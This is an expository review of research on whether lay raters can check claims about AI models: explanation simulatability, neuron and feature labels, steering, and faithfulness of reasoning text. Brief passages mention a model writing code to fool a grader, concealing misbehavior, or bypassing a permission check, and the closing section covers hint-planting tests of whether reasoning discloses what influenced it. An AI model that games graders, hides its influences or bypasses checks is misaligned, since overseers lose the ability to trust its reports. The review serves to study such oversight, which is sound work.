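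Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled participants. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

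The experiment was small, and its participants were not typical lay raters. Most used language models often and were interested in AI research, although only two reported in-depth knowledge of methods for explaining AI. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may explain themselves better or behave more consistently. Yes-or-no questions also leave out most of what people use models for, such as getting advice, where a user often needs to know what the answer will include.

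Limpijankit and colleagues extended the method to longer answers. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they had GPT-4 Turbo break each explanation into separate points and write new inputs to which those points should apply. Students then read the model's output for each new input and marked which points appeared in it, so they were checking predictions that followed from the explanation rather than making their own. For news summaries, 81% to 89% of the points appeared, depending on how the researchers had prompted for the explanation, compared with 51% to 59% for medical suggestions.

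The students came from a language-technology lab and needed no medical knowledge, because they weren't judging whether the advice was good, which would have taken a doctor. Their agreement was higher on the medical task than on the news task, with an average kappa of 0.74 against 0.54. So people without medical training could see fairly consistently that the model's explanation had failed to predict its advice. However, GPT-4 Turbo made mistakes in breaking up 43% of the medical explanations, so the students were often working from a faulty list.

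### Predicting unexpected behavior

The questions in these studies came from datasets, and real users notice behavior that nobody planned to test. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated pipeline, CHIVE, to find such behavior and its causes. Gemma's mistake about the range was one of its discoveries. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
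2. **Screen.** An AI investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the rate changes.
4. **Verify.** A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers discard those with low scores.

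A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2. The investigator's explanations often read well, but Karvonen and colleagues assume many are partly wrong, so they use only the measured results as ground truth. They count a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved the rate by no more than 15. They leave out everything in between, where labels based on 30 responses would often be wrong. The false claims are plausible because each was a hypothesis the investigator chose to test.

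They then tested how well AI agents, rather than people, could predict these results without running the experiment. Each agent read the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural language autoencoder (the activation verbalizer mentioned earlier) describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features.

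The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
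| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools did influence the agents' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus became better at recognizing edits that had no effect (from 74% correct to 81%) and worse at recognizing those that did (from 73% to 63%). The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect.

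In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, and it filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name was the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. An agent that had read only the conversation noticed this and leaned towards the right answer, that changing the default would change Gemma's behavior. Another agent had the autoencoder's descriptions, which repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, and it decided that the default didn't matter.

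Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the result may not carry over to claims with no checkable answer. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would give the tools more to detect. Companies also tend to use these tools to make claims about what a model believed, such as that it knew it was concealing misbehavior. Detecting such a state could be useful even if it had no effect. Researchers may also select cases where a tool's output is unusually specific, while this evaluation averaged over all cases.

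These doubts are reasonable, but they don't give a rater grounds to trust the tools. A claim about what a model believed often matters because it implies what the model would have done if it had believed something else. If someone reports that a model bypassed a permission check because it thought this was legitimate, the report is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have left the check alone. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence and testing them by experiment where possible. The study also doesn't show how well people would have done. The agents' 0.81 came from some of the strongest models of the time reading long and often technical conversations, so it should not be used as an estimate for lay readers.

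### AI models as substitutes for human participants

Testing people is expensive, so many studies of simulatability use AI simulators, models that make the predictions instead of people. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including medical records, job histories and moral dilemmas, with five smaller or cheaper models as simulators. The explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap, depending on the model that wrote them. By the same formula, the gain for Hong and Roth's human participants was about 5%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and there is also reason to doubt that an AI simulator's gain measures how much an explanation helps a person.

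A simulator can often answer without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked AI simulators to predict how another model would classify texts, for example by a person's profession. They chose the texts so that the other model had classified half of them wrongly, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would match it on only 50%. Simulators that saw only the task and the category names matched it on more than 70% in several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. For one set of professions, two kinds of explanation scored exactly the same, although one listed teeth and dentistry as signs of a dentist and the other listed only scholarships and professors, as signs that a person was not a dentist.

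Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but allows another. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only named the category behind each label. It contained no information about how the model classifies texts, yet it scored higher than every real method. They tested only fairly small simulators, without reasoning, and they don't claim that the simulators ignored the explanations entirely. Still, a high score in such a test could come from the simulator's own knowledge or from an explanation that reveals the category names.

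Explanations also contain information about the task itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain shrank by only 2 to 4 points, for example from 34% of the gap to 31% for the Qwen family. They take this difference as evidence that models know something about themselves, but most of the gain did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. In their later paper *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth found the same with questions about short passages. Reasoning text from Llama-3 raised an AI judge's accuracy by 24 points when the judge predicted Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18 points when it predicted other models' answers.

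The scoring can also enlarge the gain. In Hong and Roth's first study, AI judges could decline to predict, and each refusal counted as an error. When the stronger judge saw GPT-4's reasoning text, its accuracy on follow-ups that GPT-4 had written rose from 66% to 81%. Most of this came from declining less often, since its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 86% to 88%. The human participants had to guess every time, so the same change could not have improved their scores. On questions that both judged, the AI judge's predictions matched the participants' about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from coin flips.

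The choice of simulator can even reverse a conclusion about which explanations are useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own unexpected behavior and gave the explanations to five simulators. The explanations helped the weakest simulators but misled the strongest. The strongest already predicted well from the conversation alone, and with the explanations they relied on specific claims that were often false. Lay raters might resemble the weak simulators because they have little other information to use, or they might do worse than any of the simulators because they trust a fluent explanation. Only an experiment with lay raters can settle this. It should include a group that reads another model's explanation, to test whether the original explanation gives insight into the model or only helps raters with the question.

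## Claims about what an internal component responds to

A claim about what an internal component responds to also implies predictions, but about activations rather than behavior. If a neuron in an image model responds to lizards, its activation should be high for pictures that contain a lizard and low for others. Software can record the activations, but someone still has to decide which pictures contain a lizard. That takes no knowledge of neural networks, so non-experts can help check such claims reliably, as long as the researcher chooses the right pictures and allows for raters' mistakes.

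### From a neuron to a question about pictures

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested labels that five automatic methods generated for neurons in two image-recognition models. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw 15 pictures at a time and an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle". The instructions told workers who didn't know what a ground beetle was to look it up with an image search. Each page took about 15 seconds and paid 5 cents, or roughly $12 an hour. Software then compared the workers' answers with the neuron's activations on the same pictures.

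The workers never judged the claim itself. They didn't know which pictures had activated the neuron, so they couldn't accept a label just because it sounded plausible.

Asking people to predict activations directly is much slower. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a 2026 user study in which 21 participants used five pictures to work out what a feature responded to, then predicted its activation in 16 regions of each of ten more. The study covered only two features, leafless tree branches and bodies of water, and took participants 25 minutes on average. One of Oikarinen's workers could answer for 90 pictures, enough for one label, in about a minute and a half.

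### Why the strongest examples are not enough

Many earlier studies showed raters only the pictures that activated a neuron most strongly and asked whether the neuron's label fitted them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating pictures that fit the label. It doesn't measure precision, the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron.

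Six pictures illustrate the problem: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". The table also gives the correlation between each label and the neuron's activations.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | Undefined, because the label fits every picture |

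"Animal" has perfect recall because all three active pictures show animals. A rater who saw only those three would have no reason to reject it. Precision has the opposite weakness. "Dog" and "cat" both have perfect precision, although each misses part of what the neuron responds to.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found that automatic explanations of language-model features tend to be too broad. To test an explanation, they looked for sentences that were similar to the activating ones and could prove it wrong. For a feature labelled "animals", a sentence about a bear would be a better test than one about tax law.

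Correlation penalizes both kinds of error because it uses every picture. Let *A* be a picture's activation minus the average activation, divided by the standard deviation of the activations. Let *C* be the same calculation for the raters' answers, with 1 for a picture that fits the label and 0 for one that doesn't. Over *N* pictures, the correlation is

ρ = (1/*N*) Σ *A* × *C*

A picture raises the correlation when its activation and its answer are both above average or both below average, and lowers it when one is above and the other below. For "dog", the two dogs contribute 1.41 each, the cat contributes −0.71, and the other three animals contribute 0.71 each. The total is about 4.24, and dividing by the six pictures gives a correlation of 0.71.

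Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also tested how well 18 such measures detect bad labels. They took labels that fitted real neurons well and made them too broad by adding random pictures until each label covered twice as many. Recall never fell, but correlation fell for more than 99% of neurons. When they made the labels too narrow by removing about half of the pictures, correlation again fell for more than 99% of neurons, while precision fell for only 46%.

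Ordinary accuracy did badly in both tests because, when a concept is rare, even a label that fits no pictures scores close to 100%. A common compromise is to take half of the examples from the strongest activations and half at random. This is also unreliable because it gives far too much weight to the strongest examples. Correlation calculated on such a mixture detected the broader labels for only about 60% of real neurons.

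### Choosing which pictures to show

Calculating the correlation exactly would require an answer for every picture. Oikarinen and colleagues used the 50,000 validation pictures from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Each answer cost 0.4 cents including the platform's fee, so three answers per picture would cost $600 for a single label. Testing all 1,000 labels (five methods, two models and 100 neurons per model) would cost $600,000.

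A small random sample takes little effort to label but provides little information about a rare concept. If one picture in a thousand shows a ground beetle, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none. Every answer would then be "no", leaving no variation to correlate with the activations.

Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling, which shows raters the informative pictures more often and then corrects for having done so. It works as follows:

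1. An image model called SigLIP estimates how well the label fits each of the 50,000 pictures. This is cheap but less reliable than asking people.
2. The researchers calculate *A* × *C* for each picture, using SigLIP's estimate in place of the raters' answers.
3. They draw pictures at random, with probability roughly proportional to the size of that product, ignoring its sign.
4. Raters answer for the pictures drawn.
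5. Each answer gets a weight that undoes the uneven sampling. A picture that was 20 times as likely to appear as under uniform sampling counts for a twentieth as much.

The second step favors pictures where the label seems to fit, whether the neuron is active or quiet. It favors the quiet cases because a rare concept has a very large *C*, so even a slightly below-average activation gives a sizeable product. These cases can show that a label is too broad, and a rater who sees only the strongest activations would never see them.

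Importance sampling reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the pictures. A better way of combining answers cut the cost by another factor of about five. Together these reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720, or 72 cents per label for 90 pictures with two raters each. In the small trial used to plan the study, this design's correlation estimates differed from the true value by about 12% to 16% on average.

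### Allowing for raters' mistakes

Raters make mistakes even on simple questions, such as one about lizards. To measure how often, Oikarinen and colleagues chose five neurons with clear concepts and had nine workers label each of 300 pictures. The workers disagreed with ImageNet's labels 13% of the time, although all of them had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Some of those disagreements may not be worker errors, since ImageNet gives each picture one main label even if the picture shows several things.

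When a concept is rare, an error rate of 13% can make most of a rater's selections wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures contain a lizard. A rater will correctly select about 9 of them, but will also select about 129 of the other 990. Taking a majority vote among three raters reduces the false selections to about 46, still nearly five times the number of pictures that contain a lizard.

Bayes' rule accounts for how rare the concept is. It starts from the odds, before anyone has looked, that a picture contains a lizard, which here are 1 to 99. A rater is right 87% of the time and wrong 13% of the time, so each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same number. With two votes for and one against, the "no" cancels one "yes", leaving odds of 6.7 to 99, or a probability of about 6%.

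| Votes | Majority vote | Probability that the lizard is there |
|---|---|---|
| One yes, two no | No | 0.2% |
| Two yes, one no | Yes | 6% |
| Three yes | Yes | 75% |

A majority vote gives "yes" in both of the last two rows, although the concept is probably absent in one and probably present in the other.

The calculation assumes that raters are as likely to miss a lizard as to select a picture without one, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The second assumption fails if all the raters mistake the same newt for a lizard. The first is doubtful because workers had to click on a picture to say yes, so a careless worker would probably be more likely to miss a lizard than to select another picture by mistake. If raters missed 13% of lizards but wrongly selected only 2% of other pictures, two votes out of three would mean a 72% probability that the picture shows a lizard, instead of 6%.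 A project that uses this method should measure the two error rates separately.

The starting odds can vary by picture, and Oikarinen and colleagues got their best results by using SigLIP's estimate for each one. If SigLIP gives a picture a 50% chance of containing a lizard, two votes out of three raise it to 87%. The fivefold saving came from this version, so it depends partly on an AI model's estimates. With a fixed 1% for every picture, Bayes' rule did about as well as a majority vote, perhaps because importance sampling selects pictures in which the concept is much more common than 1%. The method that produced the best labels had also used SigLIP, which might have given it an advantage, but it still came first under the fixed 1%, with a smaller lead.

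Labels from the best-scoring of the five methods had an average correlation of only 0.19 with the neurons' activations, and the other four methods averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Raters' errors lower these figures, and a yes-or-no label can't reflect differences in the strength of an activation. Even so, the labels leave out most of what these neurons do. Two of the methods used large language models to write detailed descriptions and did no better than simpler methods. The researchers suspect that those descriptions fitted the strongest activations too closely and missed the weaker ones.

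They also warn that crowdworkers may favor simple labels because they lack the knowledge to recognize specialized concepts. An image search can help a rater recognize a ground beetle but probably not a subtle sign of disease. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of neurons in a system that searches medical texts and judged whether each neuron would activate on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, compared with 15 expected from guessing. The neurons came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result doesn't apply to a typical neuron.

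### Two-option tasks

Researchers can also test whether people understand a component without giving them a label. In a common version, participants see some pictures that activate the component strongly and others that activate it very weakly. They then choose which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. Guessing would presumably be right 50% of the time.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected that participants could choose correctly without understanding the component. They replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which give almost no information about what the component responds to. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for the image model ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for another model, ViT-B/32.

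Participants could answer by elimination, without any idea of what the component responded to. In one trial, the weakly activating pictures made it obvious that the component didn't respond to corn, so a participant could reject the new picture that showed corn.

An earlier study scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. Against the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above chance and ViT-B/32 is about 26, which reverses their order. The reversal is uncertain because each baseline has a margin of error of about two points. The control still shows that the chance level on a two-option task can be well above 50%, and that researchers need to measure it for each model.

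A wrong option is harder to eliminate when it resembles the right one. In the evaluation of *SAEExplainer* (2026), a system that writes explanations of language-model features, three annotators read an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activated the feature. They picked the correct text more often with SAEExplainer's explanations than with those from other methods. If the wrong text had been about an unrelated subject, a vague explanation could have scored just as well.

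### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks with no options to choose from, so participants could not answer by elimination. They tested features from six image models, extracted with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations so that only a few features are active at a time. Participants saw one computer-generated picture and nine real pictures that strongly activated a feature, along with heatmaps showing where in the real pictures it was active. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

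The researchers recruited about 440 people online and analyzed answers from the 377 who passed the practice trials and attention checks and finished in a normal time. They scored each click by comparing the activation at that spot with the rest of the picture, with average activation scoring 50 and the highest activation scoring 100. For example, if 60% of a picture has below-average activation, a click on a spot more active than 90% of the picture is three quarters of the way from average to the top and scores 87.5.

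An AI model called CLIP measured how closely each description matched the most active parts of the nine pictures. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature scored 0.19 on average. A second measure, agreement, was the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Pointing | Match of description | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
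| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on images labeled by category. The other four are newer general-purpose models. People understood their features less well than those of ViT-B, which is about the same size. People did better with models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas.

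Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. Colin and colleagues report that confidence correlated only weakly with description match (0.34) and agreement (0.30). A project that asked raters how well they understood each model's features, instead of testing them, would have ranked DINOv2 first.

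Both tasks use a substitute for ground truth. The heatmaps are estimates of where a feature is active, and rescoring the same clicks with heatmaps made by a different method lowered the models' scores by 6 to 14 points, though their order stayed broadly the same. CLIP's score depends on how CLIP matches sentences to pictures, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish whether a description is right. Someone who ignored the hints and clicked on the main object might do fairly well at pointing, since the researchers chose features that mattered for classifying the picture. Testing people with uninformative hints, as in the two-option control, would measure how much clicking on the main object helps.

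The scores also describe whole models rather than single features. Each model's pointing test had 1,677 trials across 545 to 1,305 features, so each feature got between one and three clicks on average. In a pilot with 80 components, the researchers had found that testing more components gave a steadier estimate for the model than testing each one more often. Someone checking a claim about one feature needs many answers about that feature.

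*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 481 participants, who recognized a common pattern more reliably in features of this general kind than in single neurons. A rater who finds no pattern in a neuron's pictures may be right that there isn't one.

### Finding the odd one out

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a similar approach for text. A rater sees five short passages. Four activate the same feature and the fifth, the intruder, does not. Highlighting marks the tokens that activated the feature in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. If four passages highlight "2000 kg", "10 tons", "60 mg" and "40 min" and the fifth highlights a word in a sentence about walking a dog, the intruder is easy to spot.

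The raters found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features of a small language model, compared with 20% by chance. When the four passages came from the feature's strongest activations, they found it 78% of the time. They scored above 80% on about a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The published version, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), extends the test to 105 features and reports 64% accuracy.

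The raters were the authors, who know what features tend to look like. They also saw most features 10 to 20 times and could have learned the pattern, although they shuffled the order to limit this. On a smaller set of 40 features, two raters' scores correlated at 0.87, so they at least tended to find the same features easy or hard. How well lay raters would do is still unknown.

Scores for single features are imprecise. With ten trials, someone who guesses every time has a 12% chance of finding at least four intruders, so a score of 40% is weak evidence that the feature has any recognizable pattern.

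A high score on this task shows that raters can see something the four passages have in common, but it doesn't show what, because raters don't have to name it. One rater might think of units of measurement and another of numbers followed by an abbreviation, and both would pick the same intruder. To check the label "units of measurement", the researcher would have to test it on passages that fit only one of the two ideas, such as "about a kilogram" and "10 Downing St".

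Some evidence suggests that lay readers can apply a written label to text. For *C²R* (2026), a method of training sparse autoencoders, three annotators with high-school-level English predicted activations for 30 features. Their answers matched those of the AI model GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, though this measures agreement rather than accuracy.

### Response and causal role

All of these tasks test what activates a component, but not how its activation affects the model's later computation. A neuron may respond to every dog in a set of pictures and still have no influence on whether the model labels something a dog.

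Researchers test how much a component matters by removing it and seeing what changes, which they call ablation. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes experiments on image classifiers in which a neuron's preference for one category had little to do with its importance to overall accuracy. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a single category, but many others were unimportant.

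Removing one neuron is not a conclusive test either. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews studies of this kind and notes that other neurons may do the same job. If so, the model may still recognize dogs after losing one neuron that responds to dogs, and fail only after losing several.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that few features in a language model both respond to a concept and make the model write about it. They strengthened single features in Google's Gemma 2 models while the models wrote text, a method known as steering. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat the word "school". Another feature made the model write about hair, continuing a sentence about a woman with "a girl in the crowd, her hair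 a mess". None of the words that activated this feature most strongly were among the hair-related words it promoted. A rater who labeled these features by the words that activated them would label the first correctly but learn nothing about its effect, and would probably not think to call the second a hair feature.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, scored 90 sparse autoencoders on how well an AI judge could predict activations from written descriptions and on how well the features worked for steering. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, so in a random pair, the autoencoder with the better descriptions was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The relationship disappeared when they selected the features with the strongest effects on the model's predictions.

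A feature's effect can also depend on the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's predictions for the next token changed. Few features had the same effect in every context. For example, if a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text, its effect depends on which word the model is copying. A single successful intervention therefore supports a claim about that context, but a general claim requires interventions in many contexts.

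A clear response doesn't show that the model learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extracted features from language models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. An AI judge could often predict when these features would be active about as well as it could for features from trained models, especially in larger models. Many features in the random models responded to just one or a few tokens. A feature that is active on the word "dog" could therefore pass a rating test in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same test on a randomized model as a control.

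Lay raters can still help with causal claims once a researcher has carried out the intervention, because its results are ordinary text or picture labels. Raters don't need training to see whether a sentence mentions hair, for example. They should see outputs from many different prompts, with and without the intervention, in random order and without knowing which are which.

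## Claims about which reasoning steps produced an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Laypeople can often check whether the steps in this text are correct, but they are much worse at identifying which steps the model relied on. Judging the text seems to take no training because it reads like a person thinking aloud.

Suppose a model has to work out how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-meter sprints, three times a week. It writes that 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, and answers 540. A rater could ask three things about these steps:

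- Are they correct? Anyone who can multiply can check this.
- Do they support the answer? The rater has to see whether 540 follows from them and whether anything is missing.
- Did the model use them? Someone has to change the steps and see whether the answer changes.

A model might arrive at 540 before it writes anything. Its steps would then be correct and support the answer, but would have played no part in producing it. Another model might write that 3 × 60 = 190 and answer 570. That step is wrong, but the model almost certainly used it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this difference in terms of the route information takes from the question to the answer, either through the reasoning text or directly.

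### Correct steps and missing steps

PRM800K, a public dataset, contains 800,000 labels from human raters on whether individual steps in solutions to math problems are correct. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) used it to test how well AI judges recognize whether steps support one another. They took 450 solutions in which the raters had approved every step and had a model replace one step in each with a plausible rewrite that didn't follow from the step before.

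When the three judges saw one step and everything before it, they caught 83% to 95% of the rewritten steps but also rejected 10% to 30% of the original ones. They did worse when they had to find the bad step in a complete solution, naming the right one 56% to 68% of the time and reporting an error in 40% to 55% of the intact solutions. They were worst at noticing missing steps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the judges still rated completeness about 3 out of 4 on average.

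No people took these tests, so they don't show how laypeople would do. People may well have the same trouble noticing gaps, though, because a rater can only notice that a step is missing if they know it should be there.

### Guessing which sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced a later one. They used texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote while solving 15 grade-school math problems. By their definition, a sentence depends on an earlier one if deleting only the earlier one makes the model write something with a different meaning in its place. They measured this as follows:

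1. They chose a target sentence and deleted one earlier sentence.
2. The model continued from the shortened text and wrote a new version of the target. It always chose the most probable next token, so chance played no part.
3. Another AI model rated how similar the two versions were on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less counted as a change and 8 or more as no change. The researchers left out everything in between.

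Each question showed the text up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Only one of the four would change the target sentence if deleted. Participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited online, each answered the same 50 questions, and the higher-scoring half earned a bonus.

Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Those with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28%, and the others scored 30%. People who used AI often, or who had seen reasoning texts before, did no better. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and longer thought did not lead to better answers.

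The average combines two different results. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts, clearly better than guessing, but 20.9% on Qwen3's, worse than guessing. Something in Qwen3's texts must have drawn them to the wrong sentences. Each model supplied only about 25 questions, so the difference may come from the particular questions as much as from the models.

Agreement among participants was also a weak guide to the right answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was right on 10 of them (40%). Someone guessing on 25 questions would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 42% instead of 40%, but no number of right answers out of 25 equals 42%.

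### The sprint question

One of the questions was about James and his sprints. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and participants had to choose among these four earlier sentences:

| Option | Sentence |
|---|---|
| A | Remarks that James is doing sprints |
| B | Restates the problem, including the 60 meters |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | Proposes to start by understanding the components |

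The correct answer is C, though B looks right because it is the only option that mentions the distance. When the researchers deleted B, the distance was still available to the model in the problem itself, and the target kept its meaning. When they deleted C, the model no longer restated the distance and began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

B is a sensible answer to the question of which sentence supports the target, but Levy and colleagues asked about deletion in their instructions. The alternative beginning was there as a clue. To use it, a participant would have to know how a stock phrase affects what a model writes next, and ordinary reading doesn't teach that.

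### What deleting a sentence measures

Some of the correct answers look more like accidents of wording than steps in an argument. In another question, DeepSeek-R1 calculated that 16 glasses cost $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" That sentence depended on the opening, "Okay, let's see," which contains no information the model could have been checking. Without the opening, the model went on to state the total. Most participants chose the sentence that worked out the discounted price.

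Choosing the most probable token every time removes randomness, but it can make a tiny effect look large or hide a large one. Suppose the model gives a 41% probability to a sentence that checks the result and 40% to one that states the total. If deleting a filler phrase lowers the first by one point and raises the second by one point, the model will write the second sentence instead, and the test will record a complete change. If a deletion lowers the probability of the original sentence from 95% to 55%, the test will record no change.

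Repetition causes the opposite problem, because each copy of a fact can hide the importance of the others. In a question about sheep, Qwen3 multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by 4 to get Charleston's number. Most participants chose an earlier sentence saying that Charleston had four times as many sheep as Seattle. Deleting that sentence made no difference, but the fact also appeared in the problem and in the sentence just before the target. Only deleting every copy would show whether the model needed the fact.

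The test also measures influence on the next sentence, which may have little to do with the final answer. The models solved every problem in the study, so they might have reached the same answers after almost any of these deletions. Grade-school problems suited participants without special training, but on harder problems models may depend more on what they have written. No specialists took the test, so it can't show whether training would help.

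Despite these objections, the study still supports the narrower conclusion that educated laypeople reading easy math texts could hardly tell which earlier sentence a later one was sensitive to. On one model's texts, their intuition misled them. The study doesn't show that they would fail to recognize a step that the final answer depended on. But a rater who has only read the text is guessing when they say "the model wrote this because of that."

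### Measuring a step's effect on the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the final answer and avoided the problem of near-ties. They stopped a model at each step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times with normal randomness, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The effect of a step, which they call its advantage, is

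(share reaching the answer with the step included) − (share reaching it from the text before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, using similar sentences each time. The first check had no effect on how often the model reached its answer, but the second uncovered a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised that rate from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it almost certainly changed the share by more than 10 points. In math solutions by the small model Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2% of steps were consequential. They tested whether AI models could find those steps from the text alone. The best judge not trained for the task scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Trained judges did better, but mainly when the solution's answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained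 judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right.

The judges were AI models, so these results do not estimate human accuracy. They suggest, though, that the poor scores in Levy and colleagues' study were not only due to lay readers missing obvious clues. A model trained on thousands of measured steps could also tell little from the text of a correct solution about which steps mattered.

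Resampling can also miss steps that matter. If a model would write a calculation anyway, the text before it already leads to the right answer, so the step gets an advantage of zero even if the answer depends on it. Easy problems produce many such steps. Du and colleagues found that fewer solutions had any consequential step on the grade-school problems that Levy and colleagues drew on than on competition problems. Anyone who claims that a model "used" a step should specify which test supports the claim, because deletion and resampling can give different results for the same step.

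### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add something that may influence a model's answer and check whether the reasoning text mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint that a Stanford professor favored a particular option. They kept only the cases where the model switched to that option, because in those cases the hint had very probably changed the answer. An AI judge then decided whether the reasoning text described the hint's influence.

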